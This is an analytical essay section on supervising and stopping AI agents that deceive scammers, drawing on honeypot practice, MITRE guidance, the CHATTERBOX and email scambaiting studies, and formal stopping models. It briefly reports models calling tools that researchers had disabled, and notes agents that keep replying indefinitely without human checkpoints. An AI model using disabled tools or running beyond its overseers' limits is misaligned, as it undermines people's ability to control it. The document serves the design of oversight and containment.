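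Cheswick had the same problems as a decoy server run by a language model. He was far slower than a computer, so he decided that the machine he was imitating would be very slow. He also had to stay consistent, so he kept a numbered list of decisions about the machine, much as HoneyGPT keeps a list of changes. For instance, he decided that the machine was badly run and that it never reported errors, but he later broke the rule about errors by mailing the intruder two error messages. The intruder, whom Cheswick named Berferd after an account in the fake file, carried on anyway.

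Late that evening Cheswick pretended that the disks were failing and shut the machine down. The machine also handled the laboratory's email, and after half an hour he decided that stopping Berferd wasn't worth losing a night's mail, so he turned it back on and went to bed. At 1:55 a.m., while Cheswick was asleep, Berferd sent a command to delete every file. No files were deleted, because the trap only mailed Berferd's commands to Cheswick and never ran them.

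In the next, riskier stage, Cheswick and his colleagues built Berferd a walled-off area on a real computer, which they called the Jail, so that they could watch him type. On 1 May he logged in and used it to attack about a hundred other sites. He didn't break into any, and only three noticed and telephoned. Cheswick told them he couldn't stop Berferd legally but could supply logs of what he did, and they asked him to keep the Jail open. The other sites didn't know about the attacks and had no say. Cheswick closed the Jail on 3 May at his managers' request.

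Cheswick concluded that the Jail hadn't been worth the effort, because it was too hard to get right and never quite secure. In notes added to the reprint of *An Evening with Berferd* (Cheswick, 1994), he and his co-author admitted that they had made their decisions as they went along, and that letting Berferd use the Jail "did not have the support of management". Cheswick recommended that anyone trying again use a disposable machine and record its traffic with a second machine. His colleague Steve Bellovin had built such a recorder and cut its transmit wire so that it could monitor traffic without revealing itself.

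### Data control

The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, turned experience of this kind into rules. It ran honeynets, networks of real machines set up for intruders to break into. According to its *Know Your Enemy* (2001), the group's first honeypot allowed no outgoing connections. Within fifteen minutes, an intruder realised something was wrong, wiped the drive and left.

After that, the group let each honeypot open five connections to the internet before a firewall blocked the rest. Five connections were enough for an intruder to fetch some tools but too few to attack many other people. A router also blocked traffic with a forged return address. In April 2001 the group knew of no intruder who had defeated these controls, but it expected someone eventually would.

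Limits like these on what an attacker inside a decoy can do to anyone outside it are called data control. A later edition, the Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* (2005), explains the principles behind them. Data control always takes priority over data capture, the recording of what the intruder does, so an operator should protect bystanders even if it means learning less.

The controls should also be layered, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces another. If any of them breaks, for example because a program crashes or a disk fills up, the system should "fail closed", which means blocking all outgoing traffic. Whenever an intruder seems to have got in, a trained person should watch in real time and be ready to shut everything down. The group warns that these measures reduce the risk but can't remove it. A list of requirements in O'Reilly's *Honeypots* also includes at least two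 separate ways of alerting the operator.

The group's advice on human monitoring changed between the two editions. In 2001 it couldn't afford to watch its network around the clock, so it relied on the automatic limit, but it thought anyone who could pay for constant monitoring could allow unlimited connections. By 2005 it wanted a person monitoring the network as well as the automatic controls, because a person might recognise a new kind of attack that the controls would miss.

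### Isolated and integrated environments

An operator also has to decide how close the decoy should be to real systems. MITRE distinguishes between isolated environments, which are separate from an organisation's working computers, and integrated ones, which place decoys among those computers. An integrated decoy can catch a dishonest employee, who would never visit a separate network. An isolated decoy is safer when the operator wants to encourage an attacker to act freely, because no real equipment is at risk.

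MITRE's *Adversary Engagement Operation Build Guidance* (2022) warns against making an integrated decoy an exact copy of the company's standard computer. An intruder who broke into the copy would learn the weaknesses of all the real ones.

The same guidance requires the monitoring system to keep working throughout. Without monitoring, the operator can't tell whether the attacker has broken a limit set in advance, such as a ban on using the decoy to attack outsiders. MITRE therefore keeps the monitoring as separate from the decoy as possible, so the attacker can't take control of it. In one design, the monitoring system sends a signal every minute or so to a device that cuts the internet connection if the signal stops.

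MITRE also prefers removing a capability to trusting that nobody will use it. For example, an intruder might switch on the microphone of a decoy computer in a shared office and record the staff, so MITRE suggests physically removing the microphone.

### The reply is the way out

A scambaiting agent has no intruder inside it and may have no network connection worth stealing. What reaches the attacker is the reply, so data control has to apply to replies. Most of the rules have a fairly direct equivalent:

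| Rule for a decoy computer | Equivalent in a conversation |
|---|---|
| Data control takes priority over data capture | The operator would sooner lose a promising scammer than send a doubtful reply |
| Controls come in layers | A reply has to pass fixed rules as well as any check by a model or a person |
| A failure blocks all outgoing traffic | If a check crashes or doesn't finish, the system sends nothing |
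| A person watches in real time | Someone reads the conversation while there is still time to change it |
| Monitoring survives and stays out of the attacker's reach | The log and the off switch run outside the model, and replies stop if logging stops |
| Real systems stay separate | The agent can't open customer records or use staff accounts |

A numerical limit works less well for replies than for connections. A firewall that allows only five connections limits the damage without inspecting their contents. Five replies could all be harmless, or the first could contain a customer's home address, so a person or a program has to read them.

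In email and chat, the system can fail closed with little risk of alerting the scammer. People often take hours to answer a message, so a delay while the system holds a reply doesn't seem strange. A caller notices silence within seconds, which makes phone calls much harder to supervise.

A bank's agent may also affect systems outside its containment through the intelligence it collects. CommBank says Apate's agents feed what they learn directly into its scam control systems. Even if the agents have no access to the bank's computers, words that a scammer chose still end up there, so the bank still needs to check each detail before acting on it.

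### What the agent doesn't have

The most dependable limits work like the missing microphone. An attacker can't persuade an agent to use something it doesn't have.

In CHATTERBOX, each persona has its own email address and social media accounts, created for the project, so an attacker who took one over would gain nothing belonging to a real person. The personas' money is also invented. In one trial conversation, the agent told a scammer it had a bit over $300 in bitcoin, but it had none to steal.

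The agent also has no tools of its own. Spokoyny and colleagues found that models sometimes called tools even when the researchers had explicitly disabled them. CHATTERBOX therefore uses fixed rules to detect a change of platform or a request for a selfie. When a rule matches, a person decides whether to go ahead.

This design fails closed. If a rule misses a request, the agent keeps chatting and nothing else happens. If the model used tool calls instead, a mistake could send a picture or move the conversation without anyone's approval.

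The model has little freedom even after a person approves. The reviewer chooses the selfie from a small set that the team made and checked in advance. The first message on WhatsApp and the first reply to a stranger each come from a few templates.

An attacker's text may influence a model that scores replies for privacy risk, but it can't change a fixed rule. A rule, however, catches only what its author foresaw. For example, a search for phone numbers won't catch a reply that describes a real person's house. There is good reason to use both checks, since they miss different things.

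Spending is easier to control, because a budget is a simple count like the honeynet's five connections. For a system like CHATTERBOX, whose model cost about $2 a day at most, a cap of $10 a day would leave plenty of room for normal use and keep the bill small even during a flood of messages. The cap needs to be set in separate software or in the account with the model's provider, so the agent can't raise it. Once the system reaches the cap, the persona stops answering until the next day, as a real person might.

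### Human checkpoints in CHATTERBOX

People control several stages of a CHATTERBOX conversation. First, a reviewer looks at a stranger's opening message, username and profile picture, and the persona the stranger contacted, then either ignores the message or picks a stock greeting.

A person has to approve ten exchanges before the conversation can run automatically. The system then stops for a compulsory check after every ten further messages from the scammer, or sooner if there is a selfie request or a change of platform. At a check, the reviewer can send the model's draft, ask for new ones, edit one, write a reply from scratch or permanently close the conversation.

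Unlike approval before sending, a periodic check can't prevent a harmful reply and can only stop the harm from continuing. Scammers sent about two messages for every reply from a persona, so the agent would typically send about five replies between checks. If the first revealed something it shouldn't have, the reviewer would find out only after four more had been sent.

The schedule also means that people probably approved most of what the agent sent. The typical conversation that Spokoyny and colleagues analysed had about 26 messages, and the persona would have written about nine of them. If each exchange contains one reply, a person approved all nine. In a conversation of average length, 44 messages, a person would have approved ten of the persona's 15 or so. The agent worked mainly on its own only in the long conversations. The longest, with 487 messages, would have had around 30 periodic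 checks.

CHATTERBOX's results are mostly evidence about a closely supervised agent. Spokoyny and colleagues expect to reduce the manual effort per conversation as they gain experience, but the existing results can't establish that a less supervised version would be as safe.

### Does it help if people edit the replies?

The two modes of the email platform that Siadati and colleagues studied, with and without editing by staff, allow a rough comparison.

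| | Drafts sent unaltered | Staff could edit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 120 days | 34 days |
| Engagements opened | 1,865 | 773 |
| Share in which the scammer disclosed an account | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| Average messages before disclosure | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| Average time to disclosure | 8.9 days | 3.8 days |
| Time by which 90% of disclosures had come | 25.3 days | 7.5 days |

When staff could edit the model's drafts, they sent 1,905 of 2,760 (69%) unchanged. This suggests that the model usually wrote something acceptable, but the figure is doubtful. Later in the paper, Siadati and colleagues write that staff adopted fewer than half of the drafts unchanged. They also report shares of 51.5% in successful engagements and 33.2% in unsuccessful ones, and the overall share can't be higher than both. However, the typical edit was zero characters, which fits a figure above half.

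Scammers disclosed accounts about equally often whether or not staff could edit the model's drafts, but they did so much sooner on average when staff could. Siadati and colleagues conclude that human oversight speeds up disclosure. That may be true, but the two modes ran in separate periods, and scammers were not randomly assigned to them. The platform's instructions to the model also changed over the five months, so the later version may have worked better regardless of staff editing.

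The averages also exaggerate the difference. The median time to disclosure was 3.2 days when staff could edit and 3.3 days across both modes, so the gap in the averages comes from a minority of very slow disclosures. The mode with editing lasted 34 days, which left less time for slow disclosures and could have lowered its average even if editing had no effect. However, the paper also reports a silence of 126.8 days in that mode, so it isn't clear how strictly the periods applied.

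The comparison can't show whether an agent is safe without supervision, because staff reviewed every message even in the "LLM-only" mode. Siadati and colleagues don't report how many drafts the reviewers held back, or how many edits removed something harmful rather than just improving the tone. An operator could collect this information with little effort by having reviewers record a reason for each change. The records would show how much harm the reviewers were preventing, and so how risky it would be to remove them.

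### Six people and 2,249 conversations

A small project can manage this much review. When staff could edit replies, the email platform sent about 81 a day, which one person could read in an hour or two. In CommBank's far larger service, agents held more than 272,000 conversations between August 2025 and April 2026, with six staff overseeing them. The CommBank figures come from Reverseau's *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers*, which summarises The Australian Financial Review's *How CBA is using AI bots to trap and disrupt global scammers* (2026).

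On one afternoon that month, 2,249 conversations were under way at once, or about 375 per staff member. Spending one minute on each conversation would have taken the whole team more than six hours, so they can't have been approving each message.

Staff seem mostly to follow up on what the agents flag. The agents raised 81 alerts overnight, and staff reviewed them during business hours. Reverseau doesn't explain what triggers an alert. If an alert means that a scammer has named a new account, reviewing it protects customers but does little to catch a misbehaving agent.

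In one of these conversations, a scammer posing as Elon Musk exchanged 258 messages with an agent over 48 hours before naming an Australian bank account. If the scammer wrote two thirds of the messages, as in CHATTERBOX, the San Diego rules would have required approval of the first ten exchanges and then about 15 checks over the two days, some of them probably at night.

Published counts of "bots" are a poor guide to how much supervision such a service needs. Asian Banking & Finance's *CBA deploys AI bot army to study scam attacks* reports 10,000 voice bots and 2,500 message bots, but Startup Daily reports these figures as the number of calls and texts the service can answer in a day. Antonelli's figure of 350,000 bots may actually be a count of conversations, since CommBank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* reports more than 350,000 conversations. The number of simultaneous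 conversations per reviewer would be more useful.

Apate's entry in an Australian government directory, the National AI Centre's *Apate.ai*, calls the agents autonomous and mentions "oversight controls" without describing them. Outsiders can't tell from the entry whether the controls are good.

A service of this size could still have people read a random sample of conversations. One percent of 272,000 is 2,720, or about 11 a day, which six people could manage. If one conversation in a thousand harmed somebody, 272 would have been harmful, and the sample would have contained about three of them. That is enough to alert the operator to a problem, but it would not help the people in the other 269.

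Most of the protection at this scale therefore has to come from limits that work without a reviewer, such as keeping customer records and tools away from the agent. Phone calls depend on these limits even more, because a person can't approve each sentence before the agent speaks it. A supervisor can listen in and cut off a call that is going wrong, but can follow only one call at a time.

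## When should the agent stop?

A person who baits scammers eventually gets bored or has other things to do. Even Cheswick went to bed while Berferd was still typing. An agent doesn't get tired, and its operator has usually told it to keep the attacker talking. If the attacker is also a program, the conversation can continue until someone notices or the money runs out.

The usual measures of success make this worse. Apate and Netsafe publicise the hours scammers have lost, so an engagement that should already have ended still adds to the total. MITRE's handbook lists the length of "meaningful engagement" among its sample measures of success, though it says that these measure work done and that effectiveness is very hard to measure. It also says that operations can easily run too long if nobody has defined success.

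### A bot with no natural end

In October 2026 Marcus Hutchins, a British security expert who helped stop the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, presented a bot that argues with online harassers. According to Tech Times UK's *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (2026), when someone left an abusive comment, Hutchins looked through the account's history. If it seemed to belong to a serial harasser, he added it to a watchlist, and a language model then answered that account's replies automatically.

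Hutchins reasoned that blocking harassers leaves them free to find someone who will be hurt more. He said the bot's goal was to "guarantee a reply from the troll". The bot can never finish that job, because it answers each reply to get another. A scambaiting agent at least has a task it can complete, such as obtaining an account number.

Hutchins tested the bot for three days. One user spent about 20 minutes a day arguing with it until Hutchins revealed what was going on, and the account then went private. Another argued with the bot underneath the post in which Hutchins had revealed it. Hutchins turned off the automatic replies and told this user that they had been talking to a bot, but the user kept going. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that an operator can't count on people to leave, even once they know they have been talking to a bot.

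### Gating criteria

MITRE's solution is to set gating criteria, the conditions that trigger a pause or stop, before the operation begins. Its handbook calls that pause or stop "unnegotiable". MITRE's *Mission Essential Task List (METL)* (2022) lists setting these criteria first among a team's tasks and divides the work into four parts: exit criteria and procedures for escalating a problem, a definition of success, an acceptable level of risk, and an acceptable response time.

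Response time is easy to overlook. Leaving overnight alerts for staff to review the next morning, as CommBank does, in effect means accepting a delay of several hours before anyone can act on them.

The handbook makes the operational coordinator responsible for working out the criteria with the analysts, the monitoring team, and people from outside the team, including lawyers and managers. The team lead then writes rules of engagement, which set out what may and may not happen in the decoy. The rules must specify how quickly the team has to detect harm to outsiders and how it should respond to each kind. Managers and lawyers review the plan, and the coordinator checks that everyone on the team understands the final version.

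| Situation | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The operation may be about to break a rule | Monitoring team | Suspend it, and escalate the problem before resuming |
| The operation has reached its goal or another agreed end point | Monitoring team or coordinator | End it |
| Something happens that the rules don't cover | Coordinator | Decide whether continuing fits the spirit of the rules and the risk that lawyers and managers have accepted |
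| The operation has to shut down | System administrator | Make sure the shutdown is immediate |
| The operation has ended | Coordinator | Review what led to the end, whether or not it succeeded |

The monitoring team can suspend an operation on a suspicion but has to consult others before restarting it, so the default when in doubt is to pause. Most agents by default keep replying unless someone intervenes.

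MITRE wrote this procedure for a team that gives each operation its full attention. Six people overseeing more than 2,000 conversations can't follow it for each one, so software would have to apply most of the criteria. The handbook allows machines to shut themselves down when they detect certain conditions, but it gives no thresholds, so each operator has to choose its own.

### Five reasons to stop

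The published stopping conditions fall into five groups. The table compares MITRE's guidance for decoy computers with rules for conversations with scammers, most of which come from CHATTERBOX.

| Reason to stop | Decoy computers | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | The team has the intelligence it wanted | A reviewer closes a conversation that has succeeded |
| Nothing more to learn | The attacker has left, or the defender is no longer getting anything useful | A reviewer closes an exhausted conversation, or the scammer has been silent for 28 days |
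| Risk threshold crossed | The team can't guarantee safety, or the attacker is checking whether the system is real | The scammer wants the persona to install an app |
| Wrong person | The visitor turns out to be a security researcher | The conversation doesn't clearly look like a scam |
| Loss of monitoring | The monitoring system's regular signal stops, which cuts the connection | Nobody has completed a compulsory check, so the system holds its replies |

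MITRE doesn't list a security researcher's arrival as a gating criterion, but it does suggest preparing for it by leaving an encrypted explanation of the operation inside the decoy. If a researcher breaks in and believes they have found a real weakness, the team can give them the password to prove that the system was a decoy all along.

An agent can stop when it reaches its goal, but the operator has to define that goal narrowly enough for someone to recognise when this has happened. Spokoyny and colleagues designed CHATTERBOX to get scammers to reveal as many payment methods as possible. With that goal, getting one account number is a reason to continue and try for another, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

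How an engagement ends can matter too. If the attacker must never learn about the decoy, MITRE suggests faking an ordinary breakdown, as Cheswick did when he pretended his disks were failing. If discovery would do no harm, MITRE thinks it may make sense to continue until the attacker loses interest or tries something the rules forbid. That advice suits an isolated decoy computer better than a conversation, because a scammer who discovers the deception may retaliate against a real customer.

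### CHATTERBOX's rules

CHATTERBOX never tries to revive a conversation that the other person has dropped. Spokoyny and colleagues adopted this rule mainly to protect innocent people who had decided to leave.

The rule against writing first ends a conversation only when the other side stops writing. If the scammer also uses an AI agent that answers every message, the rule never ends the exchange. CHATTERBOX's compulsory checks would bring such an exchange to a reviewer's attention, but an unsupervised system with the same rule could continue indefinitely.

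A second rule permanently closes any conversation that isn't clearly consistent with the scams under study. This treats unclear cases as innocent, so the researchers lose some scammers but avoid prolonging conversations with some innocent strangers.

Reviewers have to make this judgement during the first ten exchanges, when few scammers have mentioned payment. Often the best clue is a request to change apps. Spokoyny and colleagues put the median point for this request at 11 messages in one passage and 24 in another. Ten exchanges are roughly 30 messages at CHATTERBOX's usual ratio, so the typical request would fall within the reviewed period by either figure. But honest people also suggest moving to WhatsApp, so reviewers will probably make some mistakes in both directions.

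The reviewer can set a conversation aside in two ways. "Ignore" hides it until some time has passed or the other person writes again. "Halt" closes it permanently, and is for conversations that aren't scams, are no longer useful or have succeeded.

In the trial conversation about a fraudulent trading app, the scammer asked the persona on day 12 to install the app. The persona never installed it or pretended to have done so, but the team let the conversation continue and ended it after 28 days. The scammer then wrote, "I'm very worried about you". Continuing for up to 16 days after the request might have led the scammer to reveal more, while the persona still refused the step the scam depended on.

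### What would a time limit cost?

The email platform's records can be used to estimate how many disclosures different time limits would have missed. Siadati and colleagues report that 21.5% of the 466 disclosures came within 24 hours of the start of the engagement, half within 3.3 days, and 90% within 18.9 days.

| Time limit | Disclosures kept | Disclosures lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 366 |
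| 3.3 days | 233 | 233 |
| 18.9 days | 419 | 47 |
| None | 466 | 0 |

Extending the time limit from 3.3 to 18.9 days would have gained 186 accounts. Removing it would have gained only 47 more, and the slowest of those took over 120 days. A limit of about three weeks therefore looks reasonable for this kind of scam, if the operator wants one.

The benefit of a time limit is less obvious, because an email thread costs almost nothing and puts nobody at risk while nobody is writing. An operator might do better to close threads that have gone quiet.

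Siadati and colleagues measured the longest each scammer went silent before writing again. The silence lasted more than a week in 13.5% of the 1,285 answered engagements. If the platform had closed every thread after a week's silence, it would have cut off about 173 scammers who later came back. If a third of them disclosed an account, the platform would have lost up to 58 disclosures. The actual number would probably be lower, because some would have disclosed before going quiet, and slow repliers disclosed less often.

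Siadati and colleagues recommend a 28-day cut-off because only 5% of engagements, about 64, resumed after more than 28 days of silence. Their analysis of silences can't show how many disclosures this cut-off would lose, because it leaves out most of the successful engagements.

An operator could avoid much of the loss by pausing the conversation when the scammer goes silent. The agent would send nothing more, and if the scammer wrote again, a person would decide whether to resume. CHATTERBOX's "Ignore" button already works much like this.

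Stopping after success would probably save more. Scammers named an account after an average of 10.3 messages and 7.4 days, but successful engagements lasted an average of 23.4 messages and 14.8 days. More than half of the messages in a typical successful engagement therefore came after the disclosure. This comparison is rough because the two averages use different counts of successes. Still, 13 extra messages in each of 466 engagements would total about 6,000, or nearly a third of all the messages the two sides sent.

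Some of those messages may have produced a second account or confirmed the first, but Siadati and colleagues don't report how many did. The extra messages also weaken their argument that persistence leads to disclosure, because they count toward the length of a successful engagement but came after the disclosure.

### Why a short message limit fails

A limit on messages would control risk more directly than a limit on days. It would also work well for the email scams, where 81.3% of the 466 disclosures came within 15 messages, 96.6% within 30, and all within 60.

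The same limits would make CHATTERBOX ineffective. In conversations where a scammer gave a CashApp account, the account first appeared after a median of 70 messages. For cryptocurrency addresses, the median was 74.

| Message limit | Email platform | CHATTERBOX |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Keeps about 379 of 466 disclosures | Loses most payment details and most links |
| 30 | Keeps about 450 | Keeps more than half of the links but loses most payment details |
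| 74 | Keeps all 466 | Still loses about half of the cryptocurrency addresses |

A limit of 30 messages would also interrupt the most productive conversations. Conversations that moved to WhatsApp had a median length of 55 messages if they began on Bluesky and 73 if they began on Truth Social. The medians for payment details may be too low because they leave out conversations that ended before the scammer asked for money.

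The right limit depends on the scam, and the operator may not know which scam it is when the conversation starts. A person could review the conversation after 30 messages and close it only if there is no sign of progress.

A very high limit is still useful as a safeguard. The longest conversation on the email platform had 206 messages, and CHATTERBOX's longest had 487. A limit of 500 would have interrupted neither, but it would end an exchange between two programs that would otherwise continue forever. A daily spending cap alone would only pause such an exchange until the next day.

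### A model of when to eject an intruder

In *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, Huang and Zhu (2019) treated the decision to stop as a mathematical problem. They modelled an intruder moving around a network of honeypots. In a semi-Markov model, the intruder's next move depends only on where the intruder is and what the defender does, and the time before each move is random.

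The model has 13 states. Eleven are honeypots, such as a decoy database or decoy sensors. One is the organisation's real network, which the intruder might reach from some of the honeypots, and one means the intruder has gone. At each honeypot, the defender can eject the intruder, just record what happens, or engage the intruder at a low or high level of interaction. In the real network, the defender can eject the intruder or try to lure them into the honeypots.

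The defender earns a reward for information, minus the cost of each action and of keeping up the deception. Rewards count for less the later they come, because old intelligence is less useful and there is less left to discover. The best action in each state is the one that achieves the maximum in this equation:

v(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + z(s, a, s′) · v(s′)]

Here v(s) is the long-run value of having the intruder in state s, and p is the probability that action a leads to state s′ next. r is the reward for the time before that move, and z is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts everything after it. The value is zero once the intruder has gone.

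The resulting policy specifies the defender's action in each place. In Huang and Zhu's example, the resource-intensive high level of interaction was worthwhile only at the decoy database, the intruder's main target. At the three honeypots connected to the real network, the defender used the low level to draw the intruder away from real systems or make a break-in there less likely.

This policy depends on where the intruder is, not on how long the engagement has lasted. Discounting doesn't create a time to stop either, because it shrinks future gains and losses together. If continuing the engagement is worth more than zero in a given state today, it will be worth the same in that state tomorrow.

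The example is also a poor guide to stopping, because its calculation describes an engagement that never ends. Huang and Zhu calculate that, in the long run, the intruder is in the honeypots 91% of the time, including 41% at the database. If the intruder had any continuing chance of leaving for good, both figures would fall to zero.

Huang and Zhu conclude that a small chance of the intruder reaching the real network is worth accepting to get better information. The Honeynet Project's rule puts preventing harm to outsiders ahead of learning, so it forbids that kind of trade. An operator who follows the rule would first exclude any action that could hurt an outsider, and only then use a model like Huang and Zhu's to choose among the rest.

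In practice the defender doesn't know the probabilities, so Huang and Zhu had software learn the policy by trial and error. In 100 simulated runs, its estimate of one key value settled after about 400 steps, but a real attacker might leave long before that. The software also sometimes tries actions at random, which is harmless in a simulation but risky with a live intruder. Huang and Zhu acknowledge both problems and add that an attacker who detects the honeypot could deliberately mislead the software.

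### A threshold for acting

*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) models a defender who can't see what the attacker is doing and has to decide when to interrupt the service to deal with a possible intrusion. The model covers an ordinary company network rather than a honeypot.

The network has three possible states: no intrusion, an intrusion under way, or the end of the process. Every 30 seconds, the defender sees the number of security alerts and login attempts, then either continues or takes a defensive action. Hammar and Stadler call each defensive action a "stop". The defender can stop up to three times, in a fixed order. The first stop cancels user certificates, the second blocks suspicious addresses, and the third blocks all incoming traffic, including traffic from customers.

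The defender combines all the evidence so far into a belief b, the probability that an intrusion is under way. It earns 1 point per step for keeping the service running and loses 10 points per step during an intrusion if one defensive action is enough to end it. Waiting one more step therefore earns 1 − 10b on average, which is negative once b exceeds 10%. The best moment to act also depends on the reward for stopping an intrusion and on what the defender expects to see next.

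Hammar and Stadler proved that the best policy with a single action is to act when b reaches a threshold and otherwise continue. With several actions, each has its own threshold, provided the evidence meets a technical condition, which holds, for example, if an intrusion tends to produce more alerts. The threshold never falls as the defender uses up actions, so the last action, cutting everybody off, requires at least as much certainty as the first.

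To find good thresholds, the researchers' software simulated attacks in pairs, with slightly different thresholds for each, and moved towards whichever did better. The simulations used 21,000 measurements from a working copy of a network. The two more skilled attackers triggered alerts that looked mostly like those from normal traffic, and a good threshold can't make up for such weak evidence. A defender trying to tell a patient scammer from a friendly stranger has much the same problem.

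Using several thresholds fits MITRE's distinction between pausing and ending an operation. A moderate suspicion that a stranger is innocent, or that a scammer has recognised the agent, could be enough to bring in a reviewer, while ending the conversation permanently might need stronger suspicion. But neither model is ready to be used for these decisions, because conversations violate several of their assumptions.

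| Assumption | Model | Why a conversation breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The defender always knows the attacker's state | Huang and Zhu | The agent can't see how suspicious the scammer is |
| Only the present state affects what happens next | Huang and Zhu | A scammer may remember a contradiction from two weeks ago |
| Information arrives at a steady rate in each state | Huang and Zhu | Most of the value may come at once, in a single account number |
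| The attacker follows a fixed sequence of steps | Hammar and Stadler | The scammer adapts to each reply |
| A set number of defensive actions ends the attack | Hammar and Stadler | A scammer can return from a new account |
| The defender knows what normal and hostile activity look like | Hammar and Stadler | Innocent strangers and scammers can write the same opening messages |

In both models, someone also has to choose the rewards. Hammar and Stadler's defender loses points when an intruder is in its own network, and Huang and Zhu's loses value when an intruder reaches the real systems. Neither model includes a penalty for deceiving an innocent stranger or getting a trafficked worker punished. An operator who left those harms out would get a policy that keeps the conversation going too long, even if the rest of the model were accurate.
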